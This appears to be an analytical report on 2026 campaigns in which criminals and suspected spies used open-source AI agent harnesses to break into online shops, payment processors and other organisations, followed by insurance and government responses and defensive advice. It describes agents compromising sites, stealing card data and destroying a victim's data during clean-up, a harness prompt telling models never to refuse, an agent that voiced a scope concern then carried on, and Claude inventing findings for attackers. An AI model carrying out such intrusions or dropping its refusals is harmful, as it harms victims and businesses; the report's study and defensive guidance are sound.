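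A victim whose working key was on a panel was at risk even if the AIA0001 operator never came back. For example, if the agents had recorded the key to a shop's email service, it would still work after the owner deleted the web shell and repaired the flaw, because the key belongs to an account at another company. A second criminal who had copied the key from the panel could email the shop's customers from its real account and ask them to pay again for a delayed order. The shop's server would show no sign of this, because the emails would never pass through it.

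The owner therefore has to replace every password and key the intruder could have read on the server, and check the accounts those open for unexplained activity. Taking the panel offline stops new readers but doesn't remove copies already made. The victims also can't easily find out who visited the panel, because any record of that would be on the operator's server.

A failed project could also leave secrets on a panel. Agents that found a key but failed to place a web shell would still have recorded the key as a useful discovery, so a warning sent only to companies where the break-in succeeded could have missed some exposed keys.

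Companies are often slow to replace exposed keys. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, an article promoting the secret-finding tool TruffleHog, describes a test that followed 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. After a month, 74% still worked. Owners who cancelled a key almost always did so within three days. The 74% can't be compared directly with NorForge's 11%, because the researchers chose and tested the two sets of secrets differently. The GitHub leaks were in the owners' own public files, where they could have noticed them, but AIA0001's victims had no reason to look for their keys on a stranger's control panel. Most would have needed someone to tell them.

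NorForge said it was working with Reuters to notify the affected organisations and get the panels taken down, according to Radar Digital. The most useful warning would also list the exposed keys, since an owner who hears only about a web shell may delete it and think the problem is solved.

### Disclosures after October

The AI search company Perplexity later disclosed an attack with the same software. Nexo Causal's *Perplexity diz que agente de IA autônomo tentou roubar credenciais de nuvem* (2026) reports that the attack began in late October, about when NorForge published its findings, and lasted around two weeks. The attacker tried to steal credentials for Perplexity's cloud account, which would have given access to advanced AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. At its peak, the attack sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity detected it on 2 November and said the attack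 had failed. More than 10,000 files that the attacker left exposed on a server showed that the tool was Cairn.

Nexo Causal does not connect this attack with AIA0001, and the target was quite different from a mid-sized shop. But the case shows that a criminal who steals the key to a company's AI account can also run agents at that company's expense. If any of the working keys on the October panels were for AI services, a thief could have used them to pay for the next set of break-ins.

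Disclosures by the October victims would be harder to recognise. A company that tells its customers about a break-in usually says that an unauthorised person accessed its website. It may not know that the intruder used AI agents, and has little reason to mention Cairn if it does. Since most of the victims' names are not public, an outsider reading such a notice from an Australian shop could not tell whether the shop was one of them. Reuters and NorForge could check the notice against the victims they had identified.

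The law also doesn't require companies to disclose many break-ins. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. An intrusion limited to one website would rarely be material to a company the size of Deere or Cummins. Customer notification laws generally apply when a breach involves personal information, so a company in SharkNinja's position, with only product support information on the site, might have nobody to notify.

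Card fraud can take longer to appear and is hard to trace to a particular hacker. When customers report fraudulent payments, their banks look for a shop where all the affected cards were recently used. This can identify the shop with the skimmer, but a shop may have had more than one intruder, and AIA0001 may have sold its access to someone else. To connect the fraud to this campaign, investigators would need to match the shop with a Cairn project and then show that whoever installed the skimmer got in through the agents' web shell.

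## Other campaigns run with the same kind of agents

Nobody has shown that the October hacker stole any data, but in two similar campaigns investigators found hundreds of thousands of stolen card numbers on the attackers' servers. Those cases suggest what an operator might do with access to a hundred shops. The October hacker may also have run the first of the two campaigns.

### The September campaign

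The operator in Sela's report used Strix to look for weaknesses, Cairn to break in and Hermes to direct the campaign. Most of the evidence came from the operator's staging server.

Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 Cairn projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". The agents usually got in within a day, and often within a few hours. The server still held only 48 of the 105 projects, so Gambit could not see how the other 57 had gone. Sela expects that the whole campaign was larger than his report shows.

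Twenty-seven companies from 105 projects would be a success rate of about 26%, compared with roughly 10% for AIA0001. Some of the September agents started from a Strix report, and Sela counted partial access, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that those agents were better.

The agents reached large companies, including a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline and a big industrial supplies distributor. They also went further than a typical AIA0001 project, which ended with a web shell. In one case, they used a database flaw in a login form to read the one-time codes protecting an administrator's account. They then uploaded a program and took full control of the server. They found a password in storage that the server shared with other machines, and it led them to the company's blog.

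The thefts are the best-supported part of the report because the stolen records were on the server. About 488,000 of the more than 600,000 cards belonged to Americans, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), a Ukrainian news article.

Counts of the skimmers vary much more. Sela reports skimmers on five companies' websites, while InternetUA gives 19 confirmed sites and more than 100 others linked to the campaign. TIC's en la Web's *600.000 tarjetas robadas con agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish blog post citing the news site BleepingComputer, also puts the total at over 100. The larger figure probably comes from searching the web for shops with the same skimmer. Criminals sell skimmer code to each other, so someone else may have broken into some of those shops. InternetUA's details also need some caution, since it lists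 Kimi among the models and Sela does not.

### A clean-up that destroyed a victim's data

The September operator had given the agents a playbook of standing instructions. Some of its steps for deleting files and cleaning up after an intrusion could damage the victim's systems, and at least once they did. The subtitle of Sela's report mentions one case in which an agent's clean-up destroyed the victim's data, but the text refers to such damage in "some of the breaches", so the number of victims affected this way is unclear.

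The damage was probably an accident. A thief who wants a skimmer to keep copying cards needs the shop to stay open.

Human intruders delete the wrong files too, but they are more likely to notice when a shop stops working. An unattended agent may record the clean-up as finished and stop. If the fault is in the playbook, other agents can repeat it at the next shop. A break-in that earns the intruder nothing could therefore still leave a small company without its order records, especially if it kept its only backup on the same server.

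No published account of the October campaign describes destroyed data. But the panels would be a poor place to look for it, because an agent would not have recorded damage it did not notice.

### How much the September operator did by hand

Sela describes the September campaign as almost entirely unattended, which fits Strix and Cairn better than Hermes. Strix did 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours at the end of August, so it ran about three scans at once, day and night. In Hermes, the operator typed 1,951 prompts over 260 sessions, a few for each target.

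Most of these prompts were short instructions in Chinese. The operator told the agent to read a report on a site's weaknesses and get started, asked whether a report contained anything worth pursuing, or suggested a route to try. In one message, the operator wanted reassurance that code on an order confirmation page would not stand out.

At three minutes per prompt, including reading the answer, the operator worked for about 98 hours. The agents worked for much longer, but the operator made some of the decisions that turn access into money, such as which leads to follow and whether a skimmer was hidden well enough.

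If the October operator did similar work, Fagerland would probably have missed it, because the September work took place in Hermes and he was watching Cairn panels. So the hacker's fewer than 100 characters of tactics may accurately measure the human effort behind the break-ins but leave out most of the effort needed to profit from them.

### Whether the October operator was the same person

The September and October operators both wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops and used Cairn, apparently with the same DeepSeek model. How much these similarities prove depends on how many other criminals share them.

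At least two other cases partly match. Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker, known as knaithe and KnYuan, who ran DeepSeek in Hermes. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* dates that research to 30 July. The attackers in Unit 42's November espionage case also wrote in Chinese and ran Cairn, partly on DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was new, cheap and widely available in September, so many people starting a campaign that month might have chosen it.

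As an invented example, suppose five criminals were using Cairn in late September, and each was equally likely to be behind the October campaign. The September operator would start with a one-in-five chance. Suppose also that each of the other four had a 50% chance of matching on language, 50% on targets and 50% on the model. If these traits are independent, each of the four would have a one-in-eight chance of matching on all three, and the September operator's chance would rise to two in three.

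But the traits probably go together. A Chinese-speaking criminal may be more likely to choose a Chinese model, and someone who steals cards has to attack businesses that take them. If half of the others would match on everything, the chance that it was the September operator is only one in three.

The timing makes a connection more likely. Gambit published its report on 22 September, and the October campaign began on 25 September. Gambit had taken steps to get the September operator's servers shut down. InternetUA reports, citing the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that the attacker kept creating new ones. Fagerland saw new Cairn panels come online in quick succession, which could have been an operator rebuilding after a shutdown.

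A copycat inspired by Gambit's report would have had only three days to prepare. That would have been enough to install Cairn and start on a few shops, but not much time to build the automated selection and task feeding that Fagerland inferred. Someone already preparing a separate campaign would not have been limited to those three days.

If the September operator was still using Cairn in October, the new panels should have been online while Fagerland was searching. Because AIA0001 was by far the most active group he found, the operator may have been part of it, but could also have belonged to a smaller cluster or put the new panels behind a login. A login would have been an obvious precaution for someone who had just read a security company's account of their own server. The open panels are therefore one of the better arguments against a single operator, who would have had to repeat nearly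 the same mistake within days.

The two operators also worked differently. The September operator launched about 18 Cairn projects a day, scanned many sites with Strix beforehand and steered some of the work in Hermes. AIA0001 started nearly 60 projects a day, using standard text and no known scanning stage. The same person might have changed methods after finding that Cairn needed less help than expected. But without a shared working method, the evidence for a single operator is limited to less distinctive traits.

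No researcher is known to have publicly said that the two operators are the same person. Fagerland knew Gambit's report well, since it had led him to Cairn, but he still gave AIA0001 a new label. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because he may not have had Gambit's unpublished files to compare, and a company that finds a match may keep it private to avoid warning the suspect.

Gambit and NorForge could test the idea by comparing the wording of the 48 surviving September projects with AIA0001's standard task. Similar wording would support the idea, but criminals can copy instructions from each other. An identical login key on both sets of servers, or one OpenRouter account that paid for both campaigns, would be much stronger evidence.

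*Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) and Reuters both describe the October hacker as working alone. But if AIA0001 was a group, the September operator could have been one of its members.

The published evidence makes a single operator a serious possibility, but does not show that one is likely. If one operator ran both campaigns, the card thefts in September are a good guide to what the October web shells were for. Otherwise, two operators started very similar campaigns within about three months of each other, and shutting one down would do little to stop the next.

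### The smaller clusters on the open panels

Around ten of the malicious panels that Fagerland found did not belong to AIA0001. Snorre describes "a handful of clusters" in all.

Claims Journal reports both the card theft and the attempted robbery of a cryptocurrency exchange (a company where customers buy, sell and store digital currency). One operator may have been behind both, since EconoTimes describes an English-language operation that sought both cards and cryptocurrency. The English instructions also suggest that Cairn's criminal users were not all Chinese speakers.

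Unlike the card theft operation, AIA0001's projects usually ended before any theft could begin. When an operator sets stolen data as the goal, the agents have to keep working until they get it, and the panel can record the theft as it happens.

Robbing a cryptocurrency exchange is much harder than placing a web shell on a shop's website. Exchanges usually keep most of their customers' currency offline and require several people to approve large transfers, so controlling the website might not be enough to steal it. But a single successful theft could be worth more than break-ins at a thousand shops, because cryptocurrency payments are very hard to reverse. Claims Journal reports only an attempt, which isn't evidence that agents could succeed.

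An open panel does not always reveal its operator's victims. Snorre shows a panel, belonging to someone unconnected with AIA0001, whose project names did not identify the targets. This made the victims harder to identify and warn, though the operator may have been only slightly more careful than the others.

### Cairn in an espionage campaign

The attackers in Unit 42's November case ran Cairn from a server in Hong Kong, according to Mirko Zorz, and mostly wanted information.

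At an industry standards body, the agents found dozens of working passwords by trying common ones on many accounts. Other flaws let them log in as any customer and control the meeting and voting functions. They also overwrote a live ballot document for a standard, which was stored where files could be changed without logging in.

Zorz does not say whether the attackers wanted to change the document. An agent may have been testing whether it could write to the location. As with the destroyed data in September, the agents may have caused damage that did not benefit their operator. A changed document can be harder to spot than a deleted one, so members could vote on the wrong text.

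The agents' log of the break-in at an American teachers' union also listed about 31,000 contacts and staff password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. An intruder can often recover weak passwords from hashes by scrambling likely guesses and checking for matches. Some of the user records exposed at a programme connected with defence policy had American military and government email addresses.

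Unit 42 has moderate confidence in its assessment of the campaign's purpose and connection with China. The choice of targets supports that assessment, but five of the 19 organisations fell outside the three main target groups, and a criminal could also steal a semiconductor company's data to sell.

In the case that Unit 42 described in July, agents searched for targets and could start attacks by themselves, but the hacker carried out the confirmed break-ins by hand. In the November case, the agents also did most of the work of breaking in. The two cases apparently involved different attackers and software, so they don't by themselves prove that agents improved in between.

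One of the July hacker's agents started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the hacker's configuration files and chat logs to Unit 42.

### Cards stolen from payment processors

A break-in at a payment processor can expose people who have never bought anything from a hacked shop. In the case SOCRadar reported on November 30, three processors lost 737,793 card numbers.

SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, found the operator's working files on an exposed server. ThreatRoundup reports that the operator ran Strix 28 times against 26 payment and affiliate companies between 17 and 25 November. (Affiliate companies track which websites send customers to shops.) The card data came from a Spanish payment platform, a British payment gateway and a company serving high-risk merchants in the Russian market. Five more organisations had confirmed exposure. At a fourth processor, the intruder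 gained control of a server but apparently found no card data.

About 54% of the November cards, or 400,250, had not expired. The September theft involved more unexpired cards, at least 600,000, although the November headline figure is higher. About a quarter of the November cards came with their security codes, which many online shops require. Card industry rules forbid companies from keeping these codes once a payment has gone through.

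SOCRadar has not seen the cards for sale, but the operator had arranged them in the layout that criminal card shops use, which suggests a plan to sell them.

SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents took the cards. The evidence for Strix is stronger because its logs were on the server. The evidence for Cairn is partly indirect. Whoever extracted the cards worked through numbered "intents", Cairn's term for proposed steps. The stolen data went to a second server, which ThreatFox, a shared database of malicious servers, had listed as a Cairn machine. If SOCRadar is wrong about Cairn, a person or another harness may have carried out the last part of the theft.

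If SOCRadar is right, agents copied the card tables, decrypted the numbers, put them in a standard format and sent them to the operator's server. In that case, agents like those that broke into the October shops could also do much of the work that follows a break-in, at least when the cards are already in a database. The AIA0001 operator, however, would more often have to install a skimmer and wait for customers.

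According to Faisal, each Strix assessment started from a single prompt. The agent briefly raised a concern about the scope of the job and then continued. But the operator had first worked out which processors received full card details, and choosing targets that way probably mattered more than any instruction to the agents.

ThreatRoundup reports that the operator generated about 129.6 million username and password combinations for payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs contain no successful login with any of them.

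SOCRadar has low confidence about the operator's identity and has not linked the case to any known group. The operator's software is closer to the September operator's than AIA0001's is. Like the September operator, this one used Strix and Cairn and paid for DeepSeek through OpenRouter. In this case, login keys would be a better test of a connection than software. ThreatRoundup lists the fingerprints of two keys from the November operation, and Gambit could check whether either key appears on the September server.

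### The baseline from 2025

On 13 November 2025, almost a year before the October break-ins, the company Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credited AI with 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Tactical work here means the individual steps of an intrusion, such as looking for weaknesses and testing passwords, but not decisions such as whom to attack.

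Anthropic runs Claude and could see the attackers' requests, so its evidence of the model's role is better than the worker names on Fagerland's panels. It also had a reason to be open about the attack's limits. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. But outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90 percent figure because they do not have the records.

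A percentage like this is also a poor measure of how much an attack depends on people. If a person makes ten decisions and an agent carries out 90 steps, the agent's share of the work is 90%. If the agent then takes 900 more steps that all fail, its share rises to 99%, although the person has done as much as before. The October agents would probably score higher than Claude did in 2025, partly because they spent so long on sites they never got into.

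GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations and succeeded at a small number of them, using a framework it had built around Claude Code. The AIA0001 operator tried more than 1,200 sites with a harness that anyone can download. Part of the difference in scale comes from their aims, since spies choose particular organisations and thieves can attack any vulnerable shop. Still, by autumn 2026 an attacker no longer had to build a framework like GTG-1002's to run agents against many targets at once.

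The table below compares the campaigns in rough order of time.

| Campaign and operator | Targets | Human input | Verified harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group according to Anthropic | About 30 organisations | People chose the targets and approved important steps | A small number of intrusions | Strong on Claude's role; outsiders cannot check the percentage |
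| July to September 2026: Sela's unnamed operator | Hundreds of online retailers | 1,951 short prompts in Hermes | At least 600,000 unexpired cards from two companies; skimmers on five sites | Strong: stolen data, live skimmers and logs |
| August and September 2026: suspected spies in Zorz's account | At least 19 organisations | Often a web address and a one-line goal | Access or stolen data at 10 organisations; some totals come from Cairn's log | Good on the intrusions, moderate on the link with China |
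| September and October 2026: AIA0001, described by Snorre | More than 1,200 websites, mainly shops | Fewer than 100 characters on tactics, plus automated selection of shops | Four companies confirmed intrusions; no confirmed theft | Good that many break-ins were real, weak on the exact number and the model |
| October 2026: other activity reported by Claims Journal | Card data and a cryptocurrency exchange | Unknown | A large card theft, with no published total | Weak: short accounts without figures |
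| November 2026: SOCRadar's unnamed operator | 26 payment and affiliate companies | One prompt per Strix assessment, plus the choice of targets | 737,793 cards from three processors | Strong on the theft, medium on Cairn's role, low on identity |

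## How insurers, security firms and others responded

No insurer or broker is known to have commented publicly on the October break-ins. The insurance press mainly republished Reuters' coverage. Insurance Journal ran Satter's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents, a Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) on 19 October, the day the original appeared, and Claims Journal ran it a day later. Beinsure published a rewritten version, *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), on 26 October. Its opening summary covers the cost and speed of the attacks but not claims or premiums.

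The reprints show that editors expected insurance readers to care about the story, but none of them includes an insurer's view. For those readers, Claims Journal added only a link to an article about the market.

### The market before the campaign

That article, Claims Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026), first ran in Insurance Journal on 16 October, three days before the campaign became public, so its figures don't reflect any response to the campaign. Most of the figures come from a brief by the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. Rates, meaning the price of a given amount of cover, had fallen for four years in a row. They fell 13% in 2025 and about 5% more in 2026, so cover that cost $1,000 at the start of 2025 would on average have cost about $827 by October 2026.

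Reported US cyber losses rose from about $16 billion in 2024 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, even as insurance prices fell. Large US businesses made 34% fewer claims in 2025, but the average claim more than doubled, to over $4.4 million. If both figures describe the same customers, the cost of claims per customer rose by about a third or more. Prices therefore probably fell more because of competition between insurers than because of a drop in risk.

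Few small firms buy cyber insurance. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that 10% to 20% of small and mid-sized businesses have it. *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Helga Munger of Munich Re, another reinsurer, as saying that fewer than one in ten small businesses in the UK and Europe have it. The American share may be 20% to 30%.

These figures may help explain why insurers have said nothing. If 10% to 30% of the victims had cover, only 10 to 30 of a hundred companies could have claimed, probably from different insurers. A company that found a web shell and deleted it may also have spent less than its policy's excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays.

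Insurers tend to blame low take-up of cyber insurance on a lack of understanding. According to Insurance Insider's *Knowledge gap stymies cyber growth in middle market ‘meatball’*, brokers and insurers say the same of mid-sized companies. Hinton reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses at Lloyd's of London, was about to publish a simpler policy in plain English. But some owners may have understood the product and decided that nobody would bother to attack them, a view that the AIA0001 campaign gives them good reason to reconsider.

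### What cheap attacks could mean for underwriting

An underwriter decides whether to insure a customer, at what price and on what conditions. The price starts from the expected number of claims multiplied by their average cost. Suppose an insurer covers small shops, one in a hundred of them files a claim each year, and the average claim costs $50,000. The insurer needs $500 per shop each year just to pay the claims, or $1,000 if AI agents double the number of successful attacks.

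People in the industry had already said that claims might rise. Snape (2026) reported that view in July, after a breach involving an OpenAI system, in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*. Denise Smith's August opinion piece in Claims Journal, *We Should Be Paying More Attention to The New Wave* (2026), discussed claims from small and mid-sized businesses. Both articles predate the October campaign, so applying their warnings to it is an inference, though a fairly safe one if operators keep attacking shops that few intruders used to think worth the time.

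No insurer is known to have warned that these break-ins could cause many losses at once, so that concern is an inference here. Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. The insurer in the example would then expect about 100 claims a year and would rarely see more than 130. If one event could hit hundreds of its customers at once, the insurer would have to hold much more money in reserve.

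AIA0001 was only a mild case of this, because the agents had to find a separate way into each company. Sela also found that the methods in the September campaign mostly differed between victims. Many separate operators working this way would raise the average number of claims without making one year much worse than the next.

A sudden wave of losses would be more likely if the victims had something in common, such as a payment processor or a vendor that ran their websites. An operator could also cause one by collecting web shells for months and then installing skimmers at every shop just before Christmas. An insurer that accepted a new customer in December could be covering a website that had already been broken into in October.

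Simultaneous attacks can also make each claim more expensive, because the victims compete for the same investigators. Incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). A shop that waits a week for help may lose a week's sales or leave a skimmer running.

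Insurers were already tightening their security conditions before the October break-ins. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* that underwriters wanted documented evidence of better security, not just answers to a questionnaire. The break-ins give insurers more reason to want that evidence, since an owner who has forgotten about an old control panel will leave it off the form. But a small shop without security staff may struggle to produce the documents, and may go without insurance. An insurer could scan the shop's public systems itself, though an outside scan would probably miss a web shell.

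Cyber insurance prices may rise regardless of how insurers judge AIA0001. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in September that American prices might be near their lowest point because loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, were rising. In June, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Hemenway, 2026) linked the worse ratios to third-party claims, which come from people other than the insured company. Customers whose card details a skimmer copied could make such claims. If prices rise in 2027, the October break-ins will be at most one of several causes.

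### What governments said

No hosting company, police force or government is known to have named this campaign in public.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did name Cairn in its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The alert also lists four similar tools, including ARTEX, another open-source harness that criminals have used widely. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Mid-sized online shops fall into none of these groups, so the alert is not evidence that CISA was working on AIA0001.

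The FBI concentrated on ARTEX. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step defence plan called Countershift on 1 December. The FBI published more detailed advice four days later in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general.

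### How the advice fits the campaign

CISA says these tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' methods or the flaws they target. Unit 42 reached a similar conclusion from its espionage case, according to Mirko Zorz, and so thinks familiar defences still work. Most of the security advice is therefore the same as before.

**Finding forgotten systems.** The FBI recommends that companies list everything they have on the internet, including old services, supplier portals and applications that separate departments built. It also recommends allowing access to administrators' pages only from trusted networks. Either measure might have stopped the attack that impressed Fagerland, in which the agents got into a big company through a control panel open to the internet.

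*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal for "defensive minimalism" from Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. It means removing the functions that people don't need for their work, so that attackers can't use them. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was scarce, while everyone else faced only automated scans. Agents make it practical to study a small company's old websites and forgotten systems, so obscurity no longer protects it. This advice is more useful to a manufacturer with hundreds of web addresses than to a shop, which can't take its search box and checkout offline. But a shop can still remove an upload form or an add-on that nobody uses.

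**Fixing ordinary web flaws.** CISA tells organisations to install security updates promptly, starting with those for the most dangerous flaws. Updates don't fix mistakes in a shop's own code, so the owner has to test for those. The FBI suggests automated testing, because occasional penetration tests measure a company's defences only against attackers who work at human speed. If an attempt with an AI agent costs a criminal $5 to $25, an owner can use one to test a shop for about the same, with the advantage of knowing the code. Repairing whatever the test finds may cost far more, and a test that finds nothing doesn't prove that the next one won't find a flaw.

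**Watching for long automated probing.** CISA advises companies to look for high-volume bursts of activity, but these may be easy to miss at a busy shop. For example, an agent that sends one request a minute for 23 hours would make 1,380 requests. At a shop with 200,000 visits a month, or about 6,700 a day, that would be only about 4% of the day's page requests if each visitor opens five pages. A better sign, which the FBI mentions, is rapid changes to requests that have just failed, since ordinary customers rarely try fifty versions of the same broken address.

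CISA also recommends storing logs on a separate system. An intruder with a web shell would then be unable to erase them, and a company in Deere's position would have better evidence of whether anyone had accessed sensitive information.

Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline can take an hour. The FBI therefore wants companies to isolate affected systems automatically and review the decision afterwards, though a shop would lose sales if the alarm were false. Most AIA0001 break-ins were slow enough for a person to respond if someone was watching, but Greig reports that Canadian officials described cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

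**Checking payment pages for added code.** The CISA alert does not mention skimmers, perhaps because few government agencies run online shops. Since March 2025, the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has required many merchants to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and check for unauthorised changes. These checks matter for AIA0001's victims because a skimmer may appear months after the break-in. A web shell can remain on the server even when the payment page is clean, so the owner also has to compare the server's files with a trusted copy.

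The FBI advises companies to revoke compromised passwords and keys automatically, and to replace permanent keys with ones that expire quickly. A key that lasts an hour would not have worked for anyone who read it on an open Cairn panel the next day. Small shops can't always follow this advice, because the companies that send their emails or process their payments decide what kinds of key to offer.

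### Advice from companies with something to sell

Much of the published advice comes from firms that sell what they recommend. Sela's report recommends "a security stack that matches the AI speed", and Gambit sells security. NorForge and Palo Alto Networks have similar commercial interests.

Claims Journal's advice repeats IBM's finding that breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that use AI and automation for security, and $5.93 million at those that don't. IBM sells these products, and the organisations that buy them may also have larger security teams and better backups, so the finding doesn't show that the software accounts for the whole $1.93 million difference.

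The basic measures are easier to trust because CISA and the FBI, which have no product to sell, also recommend them. Roth's view carries some extra weight too, because he argues that detection can't close the gap even though Nextron sells software for detecting intrusions.

### Le1xia0's defence and the dispute over open tools

Mirko Zorz reports that the standard prompts in Cairn's public version instruct the model never to refuse a task. This makes it harder to accept le1xia0's statement that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks". The instruction is useful to honest testers, because models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, but a tool for proving theorems would hardly need it. Whatever le1xia0 intended, the prompts also removed an obstacle for criminals.

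The main argument for publishing such tools is that defenders need them. A small company that can't afford penetration testers may be able to run a free harness, and security firms can study the code to learn to recognise an attack. Criminals can also write their own harness, as GTG-1002 did in 2025, so keeping Cairn private would not have stopped the most capable of them.

Opponents can reply that most criminals are less capable than that. The Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the bureau's November alert on ARTEX, describes how the tool lets people with little technical expertise attack many targets at once. Attackers also benefit sooner, because an operator can start attacking a thousand shops within days of downloading a harness, while each shop has to hear about the tool, run it and fix its own flaws.

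ARTEX also shows how little a developer can do after releasing a tool. Its developer removed the code from GitHub in October 2026, after reports of criminal use. Modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition continued to spread, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet. This is a reason to think harder before releasing a tool, when the developer can still limit access to known testers or leave out the parts most useful for breaking in. Supporters of open publication can also cite it as proof that removing a tool is pointless, but the argument for caution before release is at least as good.

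Honest use of Cairn also carries risks. Snorre found security testers' panels open, exposing their clients' weaknesses. He didn't publish how many he found, and his search would have missed careful users, whether honest or criminal, so his findings can't show which group is larger.

A compulsory login on every new Cairn installation would be a modest improvement that both sides could accept. It would have protected the testers' clients and kept the passwords of AIA0001's victims from other criminals. It would also have kept Fagerland out, and the campaign might then have gone unnoticed until the stolen cards turned up.
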